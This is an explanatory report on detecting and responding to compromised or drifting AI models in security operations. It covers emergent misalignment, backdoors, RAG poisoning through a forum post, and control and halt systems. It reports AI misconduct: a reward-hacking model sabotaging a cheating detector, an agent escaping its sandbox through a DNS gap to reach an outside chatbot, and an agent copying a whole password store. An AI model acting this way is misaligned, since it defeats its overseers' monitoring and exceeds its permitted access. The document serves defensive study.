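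### Harmful shifts after fine-tuning

Deployers often fine-tune a model on a narrow task and test it mainly on that task, which can miss much broader changes in its behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

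The apparent intention behind the insecure code in the training data mattered. When users in the examples asked for the same code for a computer security class, the broader misbehavior almost disappeared. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the model was broadly misaligned only when the trigger appeared.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure such shifts inside a model. The researchers instruct a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to avoid it. They average the hidden states for each set of answers and subtract one average from the other to get a vector v. After fine-tuning, they give the old and new models the same prompts and compute

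shift = (h̄_new − h̄_old) · v / ‖v‖,

where h̄ is the average hidden state. A large positive shift suggests that the model now has more of the trait.

In tests on two open-weight models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, this shift had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the fine-tuned models' answers showed evil, sycophancy or fabrication. The same vectors were less precise for monitoring individual requests. They could distinguish prompts that encouraged a trait from prompts that discouraged it, but were worse at telling similar prompts apart. The method also requires white-box access and a trait chosen in advance.

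*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identified an internal feature, associated with toxic characters in the training text, that became more active in misaligned models. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behavior. That is encouraging for accidental shifts, but the experiments don't show that this fine-tuning would remove a backdoor.

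Later work has made the training more realistic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments used for the company's real models. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage a cheating detector in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned in some agentic tasks. Chat ratings would therefore have made the model seem safer to use with tools than it was.

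These results come from laboratory experiments, although some used training environments taken from production. None of the postmortems above describes using persona vectors to find the problem. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model could add the measurement to its release checks, because it has the weights from before and after fine-tuning and needs only a modest number of prompts. It should also test the model on subjects outside its training data, and separately as an agent if it will have access to tools.

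## What security operations tools detect today

The detection methods described so far come mainly from researchers and model providers. A SOC works mostly with the alerts built into commercial security products and the rules its analysts write in the SIEM. Analysts are alerted to a change in a model only if one of these alerts or rules covers it.

### From a model call to an analyst

An intruder who steals a developer's access key can use it to run models on Amazon Bedrock at the company's expense. CloudTrail, Amazon's audit trail, records each call. GuardDuty, Amazon's threat detection service, receives these events through its own channel if the company has turned on the AI Protection add-on. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* explains that the account owner can't change the channel's settings, so detection doesn't depend on how well the company set up its own logging.

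GuardDuty keeps a baseline of normal activity for each account and each identity (a person's or program's login). According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, the baseline covers the API command, the model, the network address and the user agent, a label for the software that made the call. If an intruder uses a developer's login to call a model the developer has never used, from a new address, GuardDuty creates a finding that names the identity and the model, with a default severity of "Low".

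The SIEM then collects the finding along with logs from other systems. A busy team might never look at a low-severity finding on its own, but a SIEM rule can raise its priority. For example, a rule could send an urgent alert if the same identity had viewed or changed the prompt-logging settings in the previous 24 hours. Vega, which sells detection software, offers a similar rule that detects a check of Bedrock's logging settings followed by a burst of model calls.

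The analyst who gets the alert asks the developer about the calls, checks the login history and, if the key is stolen, revokes it. The analyst probably needs the company's own prompt logs to find out what the intruder asked the model. Microsoft's alerts have a similar limit, since they show the suspicious part of a prompt but not the full prompt history (Appel, *AI workload threat protection in Microsoft Defender for Cloud*).

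A break in this chain can go unnoticed. In a lab test by the security firm LevelBlue, Microsoft's service accepted telemetry for days, but the table that analysts search stayed empty because a link was disconnected. SOCs can catch this by regularly sending a harmless test event through the whole chain.

Suppose the intruder instead overwrites the weights of a model that the company runs on Amazon SageMaker. Customers keep calling the model from their usual addresses with their usual software. Unless the new weights make the answers much longer, the calls still match the baseline, so nothing about them would trigger a GuardDuty finding.

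### Alerts in three products

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists 29 alerts, 17 for AI applications and 12 for agents. AWS's AI Protection has three finding types. It became generally available on July 14, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google Cloud's *AI threats* lists 71 detections, most of them for agents. The table sorts all 103 by what they detect.

| What the alert detects | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
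|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials, misused permissions and abnormal use | 12 | 2 | 27 |
| Prompt injection, jailbreaks and probing | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Data leakage | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Malicious links, and documents from outside | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Malware and other attacks on the agent's machine | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Malicious model files | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A change in the model itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 3 | 71 |

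None of the 103 alerts directly detects a change in a model's weights or a drift in its behavior. The two closest are Microsoft alerts for an application or agent that sends a user a known phishing link. Microsoft treats this as a sign of corruption and notes that the link could come from the application, the model or its data. These alerts would detect a backdoor that inserted such a link, but not one that inserted security holes into code.

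Some of the table's classifications are debatable. The table lists Microsoft's low-severity alert "Anomalous tool invocation" under abnormal use, but a tampered model could also trigger it. The refund agent in the earlier example might have done so by paying out €480 instead of €20. Google's page gives only the names of its detections, so their classification is based on those names.

Google Cloud's threat detections for AI agents mostly look for ordinary intrusions. Its *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a watcher program that collects information about processes, scripts and libraries while an agent runs. Four detections look for malicious "skills" (add-ons for agents), so they may catch tampering with the software around a model. Three others concern documents imported into a search service from outside, which is one way to plant text for a model to retrieve. The list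 includes no prompt injection alerts, but Google offers a separate prompt filter called Model Armor.

AWS GuardDuty creates a prompt injection finding only when a Bedrock guardrail detects an attack with high confidence, so customers without a suitable guardrail never get the finding.

These companies have other protections that the rows of zeros don't cover. Microsoft's malware scan for models in its Foundry catalog, for example, is a separate feature. GuardDuty's basic plan, which doesn't require AI Protection, can detect the unusual removal of a guardrail, the disabling of prompt logging, or a change to the source of a model's training data. These alerts reveal steps an attacker might take before changing a model's behavior, but not the change in behavior.

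Customers may also have fewer alerts than the lists suggest. On July 1, 2026, Microsoft moved its protection for Foundry agents to Agent 365, and customers without a suitable license lost that protection. Even existing Agent 365 customers had to redefine their blocking rules because the old ones stopped blocking that day, so a SOC that didn't read the notice could have lost its ability to block attacks without changing anything.

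### Attacks in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. It follows the design of MITRE's older ATT&CK catalog, which covers attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both catalogs group attackers' methods, called techniques, by the goals they serve, called tactics. Each technique has a number, so a SOC can label its alerts by technique and see which techniques it cannot detect.

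AWS labels its three findings with ATLAS techniques for using a model's API (AML.T0040), running up a victim's costs (AML.T0034) and prompt injection (AML.T0051). None of these is a poisoning or backdoor technique. Several ATLAS techniques that involve poisoning or backdoors leave traces in logs, but the logs often don't record the most important part of the attack.

| ATLAS technique | Usable log | What the log can miss |
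|---|---|---|
| Poison Training Data | Changes to the training data's source or files | Poisoned web pages that the developer collected in good faith |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | Downloads, digests and signature checks | A backdoor added before the publisher signed the model |
| Manipulate AI Model | Writes to weight files, and updates to the model registry | A change made only in memory |
| RAG Poisoning (planting text for a model to retrieve) | Imports and edits in the document index | A malicious edit by someone allowed to make edits |
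| Insert Backdoor Trigger | Stored prompts | A trigger that nobody has identified |

The first four have a usable log source when the attacker changes something inside the organization's own systems. The trigger is harder to detect because an analyst may have no reason to notice it even if it is in the log. ATLAS catalogs attacks, so it doesn't help a SOC with a provider's careless update or ordinary input drift.

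A label from either catalog may give little information about what happened. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *AI Threat Protection* maps Microsoft's alert about a model sharing a malicious link to the ATT&CK technique "Defacement", a term better known for describing vandalized websites, and rates the detection as "partial". The same page includes data poisoning among the threats that Microsoft's service covers, but in Microsoft's list of alerts, poisoning appears only as one possible motive in the alerts for phishing links sent by users.

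### The argument for monitoring the whole system

In a February 2026 paper on system-level threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues argue that alerts on separate parts of an AI application aren't enough. Because all large software has defects, they think operators should expect and prepare for failures and successful attacks. Safety training helps but doesn't make any model perfect, and testers who attack a system before release find only the attacks they think of. Guardrails check individual inputs, outputs or sequences of actions, and may miss an attack spread across several stages.

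Zhang and colleagues base their approach on endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on a laptop or server and connects events that look harmless separately. For an AI application, they would connect records from eight stages, from the user's prompt through document retrieval and tool calls to the final answer. In the refund example, an authorized account edited a document, the system retrieved it, and an agent issued a refund. Each step could pass its own check, but an analyst who saw all three would have good reason to investigate.

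The paper covers 14 types of threat and 43 routes that an attack or failure might take, and suggests what to record for each. One type is tampering with a deployed model. In one example, an attacker publishes a poisoned model under the label "latest", and the application loads it the next time it restarts. The paper recommends alerts for any registry update that doesn't come from the approved deployment system, and checking the model's digest before loading it. It also suggests watching for programs that attach to the model's memory, changes to the setting that specifies the model's location, and updates that change the weights by an unusual amount.

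The suggested records for detecting drift include changes in the mix of requests, versions of the document index and approvals for new system prompts. Another suggestion is to compare user satisfaction with compliance. If satisfaction and safety violations rise together, someone may be rewarding the model for unsafe answers.

Zhang and colleagues make a good case for connecting the records, but they don't build or test a monitoring system, so they have no detection or false-positive rates. False alarms could be a serious problem. If each of the 43 routes had a detector that checked every request with a 0.1% false-positive rate, and the detectors' errors were independent, about 4.2% of harmless requests would trigger at least one alert. A service with a million harmless requests a day would have about 42,000 of them flagged. Many of the proposed checks apply to files and settings instead of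 requests, which would reduce the number of false alarms considerably.

The paper notes that ordinary complex instructions can look like attacks, and that having a language model inspect every request would slow the service. It proposes running lightweight fixed checks first and using a language model only for risky or unclear cases. It doesn't cover attacks during training, including the original planting of a backdoor. It concludes that rigorous logging isn't feasible with only black-box access, and recommends that cloud providers give customers limited information about what happens inside their services.

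### Extending the tools a SOC already has

Zhang and colleagues call for monitoring designed for AI applications, but much of what they would record about tampering consists of ordinary security events already familiar to a SOC, such as file writes, administrator logins, registry updates and changed settings. Vega considers unauthorized changes to AI infrastructure a greater risk than model calls, and recommends prioritizing those changes, account activity and logging settings.

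A company that hosts its own model could start with a few SIEM rules. One would raise an alert when any account other than the deployment system's writes to the model weights folder or changes which model is marked "latest". Others would raise alerts for a deleted guardrail, disabled prompt logging or an unapproved system prompt. These events should be rare outside planned work, so the rules would probably produce few false alarms.

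The SIEM can also receive the results of behavioral tests. A script that runs a logprob or border input test every hour can log each result, and a CUSUM detector can log each alarm. Analysts can then use the SIEM to check whether the model's behavior changed just after a deployment or a suspicious login. This would give the SOC an alert for the empty last group in the table of products without a new monitoring product, though someone has to maintain the tests and explain the results to analysts.

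New tools make more sense for jobs that existing ones can't do, such as recognizing prompt injection in text or reading a model's internal activity. Customers of a closed model can use only tools that read text.

Most large US companies were already relying on existing tools in December 2025. For Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), the research firm Global Surveyz questioned 300 senior security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees. They could choose more than one answer about how they protected their AI systems:

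| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Existing tools not made for AI | 75% |
| Evaluating tools for AI security | 64% |
| No technical security controls for AI | 33% |
| Tools made specifically to protect AI | 11% |

Some of these answers conflict. The share of respondents who said they used existing tools and the share who said they had no technical controls add up to 108%, so at least 8% must have chosen both. They may have understood "technical controls" as controls made for AI, but this is still a reason not to treat the figures as precise.

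Pentera, which paid for the survey, sells products that test companies' security and benefits when executives learn that their protection has gaps. The 11% figure covers any tool made to protect AI, including prompt filters, so the share of companies with a tool that can detect a changed model is probably smaller. But more companies may have tools now, because the survey is a year old and 64% were evaluating them then.

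When asked for their two biggest barriers, the executives chose a lack of expertise (50%) and limited knowledge of where their companies used AI (48%) more often than budget (17%). That limited knowledge restricts detection whichever tools a SOC buys, because the SOC can't set a baseline for a model it doesn't know about.

### Alert volumes

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reported that AI-related SOC alerts rose 685% between February and June, and that 94.1% of them were noise. Fishbein is a researcher at Intezer, a company that sells software for investigating alerts automatically. The blog post first appeared on August 25, 2026, and The Hacker News republished it in September.

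Intezer collected the data from customers' systems. Of about 16.9 million alerts, roughly 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. Fishbein classified 94.1% of these as noise, 5.8% as real security risks and 0.02% (about 15 alerts) as real attacks. A rise of 685% means that the monthly number became nearly eight times as large. The post also mentions an 18-fold rise in six months, but doesn't explain how the two figures are related.

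These alerts mostly concern employees' use of AI tools, especially coding agents. For example, Anthropic's genuine desktop installer set off an alert for ransomware. OpenAI's Codex set off an alert for a reverse shell (a connection that lets an outsider control a computer) when it was only looking for a free port on the developer's machine. In a more worrying case, an agent copied every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file because it needed one of them.

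The confirmed attacks were mainly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none came from a company's own agent. The figures therefore don't measure how often deployed models are compromised or how many false alarms a backdoor or drift monitor would raise.

Intezer has a commercial interest in finding that most alerts are noise, because it sells software that closes such alerts. The software closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically and sent 5.4% to a human analyst. The post reports no independent check of the classifications. If Intezer missed 15 attacks, the true number would be twice what it reported, but the share of noise would barely change.

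AI-related alerts are still a small part of a SOC's work. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a median of about 100 alerts a day from all sources and a mean close to 1,000. It is based on a survey of 250 people for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. If 0.43% of its alerts were AI-related, which is Intezer's average, a SOC with 100 alerts a day would get about three such alerts a week. Another 685% rise would bring that share to only about 3%.

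A runtime monitor could add far more. In the earlier example, a monitor with a 0.1% false-positive rate produces 1,000 false alerts a day, as many as the average SOC in Kohgadai's survey receives from everything else. Many teams don't have the capacity to investigate that many more. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute study which found that most SOCs don't get to the majority of their alerts. Crogl, another company that sells AI for security teams, commissioned the study.

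SOCs may also not know how accurate their automated tools are. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 41% of practitioners said they measured whether AI reduced false alarms, but only 17% formally tracked its false-positive rate. The survey covered AI that helps security teams, not tools that monitor deployed models.

Fishbein recommends adjusting old detection rules so that ordinary agent activity no longer causes urgent alerts. A SOC that does this too broadly, by ignoring everything a coding agent does, would also miss an attacker who had taken control of the agent. It is safer to exempt specific activity, such as a signed installer with a known digest, and to keep alerts for actions like copying a whole password store. Fishbein also suggests running agents in isolated environments with restricted access, which limits the damage they can do and makes it easier to tell an agent's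 actions from its user's.

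## Responding when a model is suspected

Suppose a printer maker runs a support assistant on an open-weight model that it hosts itself. When the company's servers are busy, a cloud provider running the same model takes the overflow, about 20% of conversations. The assistant looks up manuals and customer forum posts, saves a short note about each customer for later sessions, and can email instructions or open a remote-support session. On a Tuesday morning, two customers ask why the assistant told them to download a driver from a site the company has never heard of.

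An analyst searches the stored answers and finds the site's address in 11 of the 60,000 conversations since Friday, involving nine customers. That is about 0.02%, too few to show up in any overall measure of quality. Someone may have changed the system prompt, planted a document or altered the weights. The provider may have updated its service, or the model may have a backdoor.

NIST's general incident response guide, SP 800-61r3, covers the whole process but isn't specific to AI. CoSAI adapts it to AI systems. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) focuses on the emergency itself and discusses observability (how well an organization can see what its AI is doing and why) and controllability (whether it can stop or change that behavior).

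### Saving evidence before containment

CoSAI advises making forensic copies, including copies of the weights and the document database, before containing an incident. NIST asks responders to preserve the integrity and origin of their evidence. The printer maker therefore copies the 11 conversation records, the live system prompt and settings, the document index, the customer notes and the deployment logs, and computes a digest of each copy. It also asks the provider to keep its own records, which the provider might otherwise delete within days.

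The weights in GPU memory are the easiest evidence to lose. If an intruder edited them there, restarting the server would reload the clean file from disk and erase the edit. To preserve this evidence, the company should take one server out of service but leave it running. If it suspects only one server, it should isolate that one.

Customers are still at risk while the copying goes on. A filter that holds back any answer linking to an unapproved site would protect them. The company can turn it on immediately because it doesn't change the model or its data. The company also disables the email and remote-support tools, as CoSAI suggests for agents, but leaves the order lookup running. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends isolating only the affected component where possible, and keeping a fallback mode that works without document search. It warns that organizations that can stop an AI system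 but can't see inside it tend to shut down too much.

Some containment measures can backfire. For systems with memory, CoSAI lists purging the conversation history, which would destroy evidence if nobody had copied it first. For a basic language model, it lists lowering the temperature. But if the model outputs a malicious link 60% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises the malicious link's share to about 88%.

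### The order of checks

It makes sense for the analysts to search the text the model received for the address in the bad answers before they run the other quick checks. If they find it, they can look for whoever put it there. If they don't, they have more reason to suspect the weights.

| Check | Cause it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search everything the model received for the address | A changed prompt, a poisoned document or a bad memory note | An address that the attacker split up or encoded |
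| Compare the live prompt and settings with the approved versions | A changed prompt | Harmful text inserted into an approved template |
| Compare the servers and model versions behind the bad answers | A provider update or one faulty server | A change that affected every server |
| Rerun the requests with and without each document and note | A poisoned document or memory note | A rare effect, if there are too few reruns |
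| Hash the weights on disk and in memory | Altered weights | A backdoor in the approved file |
| Test suspected triggers on an isolated copy | A backdoor | A trigger that nobody has thought of |

In nine of the 11 conversations, the search finds the address in a forum post that the system retrieved. In the other two, it finds the address in the customer's saved note. The system prompt matches the approved version.

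Three of the 11 answers came from the cloud provider. It handles 20% of the traffic and would produce about two by chance, so an update on its side is an unlikely explanation. Chance would be a very poor explanation if all 11 had come from the provider, since the probability of that is about one in 49 million for independent conversations.

The post is now the most likely cause of the answers, but finding the address in it doesn't prove this. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends recording the retrieved sources and full context behind each output. These records let the analysts reconstruct the original requests and replay one on an isolated copy of the model with its tools disconnected.

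The analysts need repeated replays as well as the original output, because a single replay would probably miss the problem. The system retrieved the post in 58 conversations, and the link appeared in nine of them, or about 16%. At that rate, one replay would miss the problem 84% of the time, five would miss it 43% of the time, and 20 would miss it about 3% of the time.

All nine customers had asked about the same printer, the LX-240. That could mean only that questions about the LX-240 retrieve the post, but the printer's name could also be the trigger for a backdoor. The analysts therefore vary the question and the post separately, with 200 replays of each combination:

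| | Post included | Post removed |
|---|---|---|
| Question names the LX-240 | 31 bad answers | 0 |
| Question names another printer | 28 bad answers | 0 |

When the analysts remove the post, the link appears in none of 200 replays, which puts its remaining rate below about 1.5% by the 3/n rule. The post also causes bad answers about other printers. Both results suggest that the printer's name isn't the trigger. The post could conceivably contain a trigger phrase for a backdoor, so the analysts also give it to an unrelated model. That model recommends the site too, so a backdoor isn't needed to explain the behavior.

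Hashing the weights is still worthwhile, because an intruder may have altered them too. Here the digests match. The import log shows that the forum post entered the index through the usual nightly update, so nobody had to break into the company's systems.

The investigation would have gone differently if none of the model's inputs had contained the address. A mismatched digest would have pointed to altered weights. If the digest matched, the analysts would have had to consider whether the approved file contained a backdoor or the model had made up the address. Replays could have helped them distinguish the two, because a planted address should recur exactly, while invented ones tend to vary. If only the provider's copy produced the address from identical inputs, the company would have needed to ask the provider what had changed.

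The Japanese guidance includes a similar invented case. A hidden instruction in a call center's list of common questions makes the center's AI tell customers that all returns are free. In the version without good records, nobody finds the cause, and the company moves the project back to a trial. In the ideal version, telemetry flags the edit and the system switches to a safe copy of the list. The case illustrates the guidance's advice but is not evidence that the advice works.

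### When rollback fails

CoSAI recommends returning to an earlier model both to contain an incident and to remove its cause. The Japan AI Safety Institute also suggests rolling back the model, retraining it, or removing the bad data and retraining only what that data affected.

Rolling back the model would not help the printer maker, because the fault is in the forum post and the customer notes. It might appear to work, though. The assistant gave about three bad answers a day, so there was roughly a 6% chance of a day with none even if nothing had changed. A team that restored the old model and saw no bad answers for a day could close the case too early.

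Restoring Thursday's document index would remove the post, but that night's update would import it again. The company has to delete or block the post at its source. It also has to correct the notes of all nine customers, because the assistant would otherwise keep repeating the address to them. If the company restores an old index, it should also restore the matching embedding model.

Restoring an earlier version of the model may not remove a backdoor. If an attacker planted it in the original open-weight model, every version the company fine-tuned from that model could contain it. Investigators should test the suspected trigger on each earlier version before restoring one. If the trigger works on all of them, restoring one won't help, and further training may not remove the backdoor completely. It is safer to switch to a model from an independent source, or to run a simpler service without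 a language model until the company finds a replacement.

NIST advises checking the integrity of backups before using them. An older model can pass that check and still have a backdoor, or flaws that the newer one fixed.

Sometimes a customer can't restore the old version of a model because the provider has retired it. Customers can prepare by testing a second model, including with their own prompts and tools. A company that hosts open weights can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of each approved model and the software that runs it.

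### Tests before returning to service

CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack after a fix, then restoring service in stages, with closer monitoring and management approval at important points. NIST's guide also recommends verifying restored systems before confirming that operations are back to normal.

The printer maker's most useful test is to replay the affected questions through the complete repaired system, including the document search and customer notes. About 3,000 replays with no bad links would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of bad links on those questions is below 0.1%. The company should also test questions about other printers, since the post affected those too, and plant a harmless test post to see whether the assistant still follows instructions in forum text.

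A gradual return to service is a weak test of whether a rare fault is gone. If the company first restored the links and tools for 5% of its traffic and the fault were still present, it would expect only about one bad answer a week, and there would be a 38% chance of seeing none in a given week. The gradual return still limits the damage if the tests missed something.

OpenAI followed a similar process in 2026, when a model for long-running tasks behaved badly during limited internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these failures. The company paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

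### What a customer of a closed model can do

If the printer maker used only a closed model through an API, it could still check its own prompt, documents, notes and tools. It would find the cause in the same way, by running replays with and without the forum post. But if the link kept appearing after the company removed all its own data, it couldn't hash the weights or search them for a backdoor.

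A customer could run its logprob or border input test to see whether the service had changed, then send the provider the request IDs, times and full inputs behind the bad answers. It should ask specifically about changes to the model, hidden instructions, filters and serving software, because the provider could more easily answer a general question about whether the model is working properly without checking anything.

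While waiting for the reply, the company can keep the link filter on, leave the risky tools disabled, move to another version if the provider still offers one, or switch to the second model it has tested. None of these measures requires knowing the cause. CoSAI expects customers to handle prompts, filtering and incident detection, while providers secure the underlying model and its servers. Drawing on NIST's guide, it also advises defining incident duties in contracts. These could include keeping evidence and answering such questions by a deadline.

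### CoSAI's sample playbooks

CoSAI includes six sample playbooks in version 1.0 of its framework, from October 2025. They cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, stolen cloud credentials and three kinds of attack on memory or retrieved data. None covers backdoored weights or behavioral drift, although CoSAI tells organizations in the same document to maintain one for drift.

The poisoning playbook runs a notebook (a file of code and notes) called "detect_data_anomalies" on a training file to look for unusual labels or shifts in the data. A person then reviews the anomaly scores and decides whether poisoning is likely. The playbook ends there in either case.

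CoSAI says elsewhere in the framework that a playbook should cover severity, containment, recovery and communication as well as detection. This sample has numbers for priority and severity but no steps for handling a poisoned dataset. It sets an anomaly threshold of 0.85, but neither of its two commands refers to that value. The framework doesn't include the notebook's code either, so a team would have to write the detector itself.

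Even a good detector could miss a small amount of poisoned data, such as the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, because so few would barely shift any overall statistic. Most deployers also don't have their model's original training data. The playbook is more useful for a company checking a small dataset before fine-tuning.

The prompt injection playbook is more useful for the printer maker because its response depends on where the attack came from. It suspends the session if the attack came from a user's message, filters the text or applies stricter checks if it came from a retrieved document, and takes the agent offline if it came from the agent's configuration. In all three cases, the playbook then alerts the SOC and records the incident.

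CoSAI wrote the playbooks for CACAO, a format that lets security software carry out some steps automatically. But the prompt injection playbook uses a "decision" step that isn't in the framework's own list of CACAO step types, so software that follows the format strictly might reject it. Organizations should treat these sample playbooks as outlines and practice them before relying on them.

A playbook for weights that may be compromised could use the checks in the printer case. Responders would isolate the running server, save the weights, compare digests, and test the suspected trigger on current and earlier versions. The playbook would also specify who can switch to another model. A playbook for drift would start with repeated behavioral tests and a comparison of recent changes, because there may be no attacker to find.

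### OpenAI's pause and halt system

On September 20, 2026, OpenAI had to contain a model that was still in training. The incident is a rare public record of how long a developer took to notice and stop unwanted behavior, though it didn't involve a compromised product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the safeguards the company now uses from training through release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), covers both the document and the incident in detail.

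An agent working on a search task was supposed to have no internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and the job ran for about two and a half more hours until someone stopped it by hand.

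OpenAI already had a rule for this situation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that staff had 30 minutes to show that an alert was false, and otherwise had to pause the run immediately. OpenAI detected the problem in the September job fairly quickly but could not stop the model as quickly, and the job continued for about two hours beyond that limit.

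OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The pause also covered using those models with tools, but not ChatGPT or the public API, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers of its systems and planned a new training run with more alignment measures instead of resuming the affected one. The company said it expected to pause again as AI develops, in a public statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

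According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central halt system stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A monitor or a person marks a job as stopped, and the software that runs the model checks for that mark the next time the job requests output. A 2026 report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, attributes the delay to a cache that briefly stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

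The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do. If the system had worked in September and staff had ordered a stop as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the job would have ended after about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of those 19 minutes would have been spent waiting for the alert. Even that could be too long for an agent that can send money or delete files, so it still needs limits on what it can do before anyone reacts.

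The halt system also stops output if the system itself fails. That is sensible for research, where an interrupted experiment is usually less harmful than an uncontrolled one. A hospital or emergency service might need a fallback that keeps essential work going without the model. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate ways to take down its public services, so customers can't infer from the 35-second figure how quickly the company could withdraw a faulty product.

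### Duties to report an incident

The printer maker may also have to tell a regulator. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require some AI companies to report incidents, but whether an incident must be reported depends mostly on the harm involved. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
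| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a national regulator | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights law | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
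| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Injury or death from tampering with weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours |

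The deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the incident, not from when the fault began. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems probably has little practical effect yet, because the main rules for that category don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. Once those rules apply, a deployer that discovers a serious incident will have to inform the provider first, then the regulator.

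Model drift could require a report under the EU's high-risk rule even without an attack. For example, if an update made a hiring system reject applicants because of their ethnicity, the provider might have to report a violation of fundamental rights. A drop in the quality of ordinary answers would not require a report.

California's law requires tampering with a frontier model's weights to be reported only if it leads to death or injury or fits another category of incident, so a backdoor that a scan finds before anyone uses it would usually not need to be reported. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is somewhat broader. It asks for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model with systemic risk. That could include an intruder altering the model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

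Companies can disclose more than the law requires. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's new process for reporting safety problems internally. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and OpenAI investigates safeguard failures whether or not they caused harm, according to 日本時事新聞. The company still decides what to publish.

The printer maker is not a frontier developer, and an ordinary support assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, so these AI rules would not normally require it to report the bad link. Other laws might require a report. If the download stole customers' personal data and the company was responsible for protecting that data, it could have 72 hours to notify a regulator under EU privacy law. CoSAI recommends getting legal advice because the requirements differ by country, state and industry. The company should warn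 the nine customers immediately, whether or not it has to report, since some of them may already have installed the file.

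## Who is responsible for a model's behavior

The printer maker found the cause quickly because one team followed the bad link from the first complaint to the forum post. In many companies, the complaints would go to several teams, each with a good reason to pass them on. The security team looks for intruders, and its login and file records show no sign of any. The machine learning team monitors quality, but there are too few bad answers to change its scores. The product team wrote the system prompt, which hasn't changed. The cloud provider is still running the same weights and reports that its service is healthy.

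All four would be right, but nobody would check the forum post, because no team is responsible for text that a nightly update copies from a public forum. If each team kept the complaint for a day, the assistant would give about 12 more bad answers in the meantime.

Companies usually assign problems by cause, sending attacks to security and bugs to engineers. That works badly for an early symptom, because nobody knows its cause yet. Even inside one company, different people can each have only part of the information, as Anthropic's staff did when complaints about Claude rose in August 2025.

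### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues found similar uncertainty among people who work on monitoring. Their report, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. They report over 250 attendees in total, although their figures for the three workshops (33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting) add up to 216.

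Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments into six kinds of monitoring, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. The table gives an example difficulty for each kind.

| Category | What people monitor | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Detecting drift |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure | Logs scattered over many systems |
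| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent and its outputs are good | The burden of collecting user feedback |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Detecting deceptive behavior |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and other rules | Keeping up with complex policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Tracing the effects of open-weight models |

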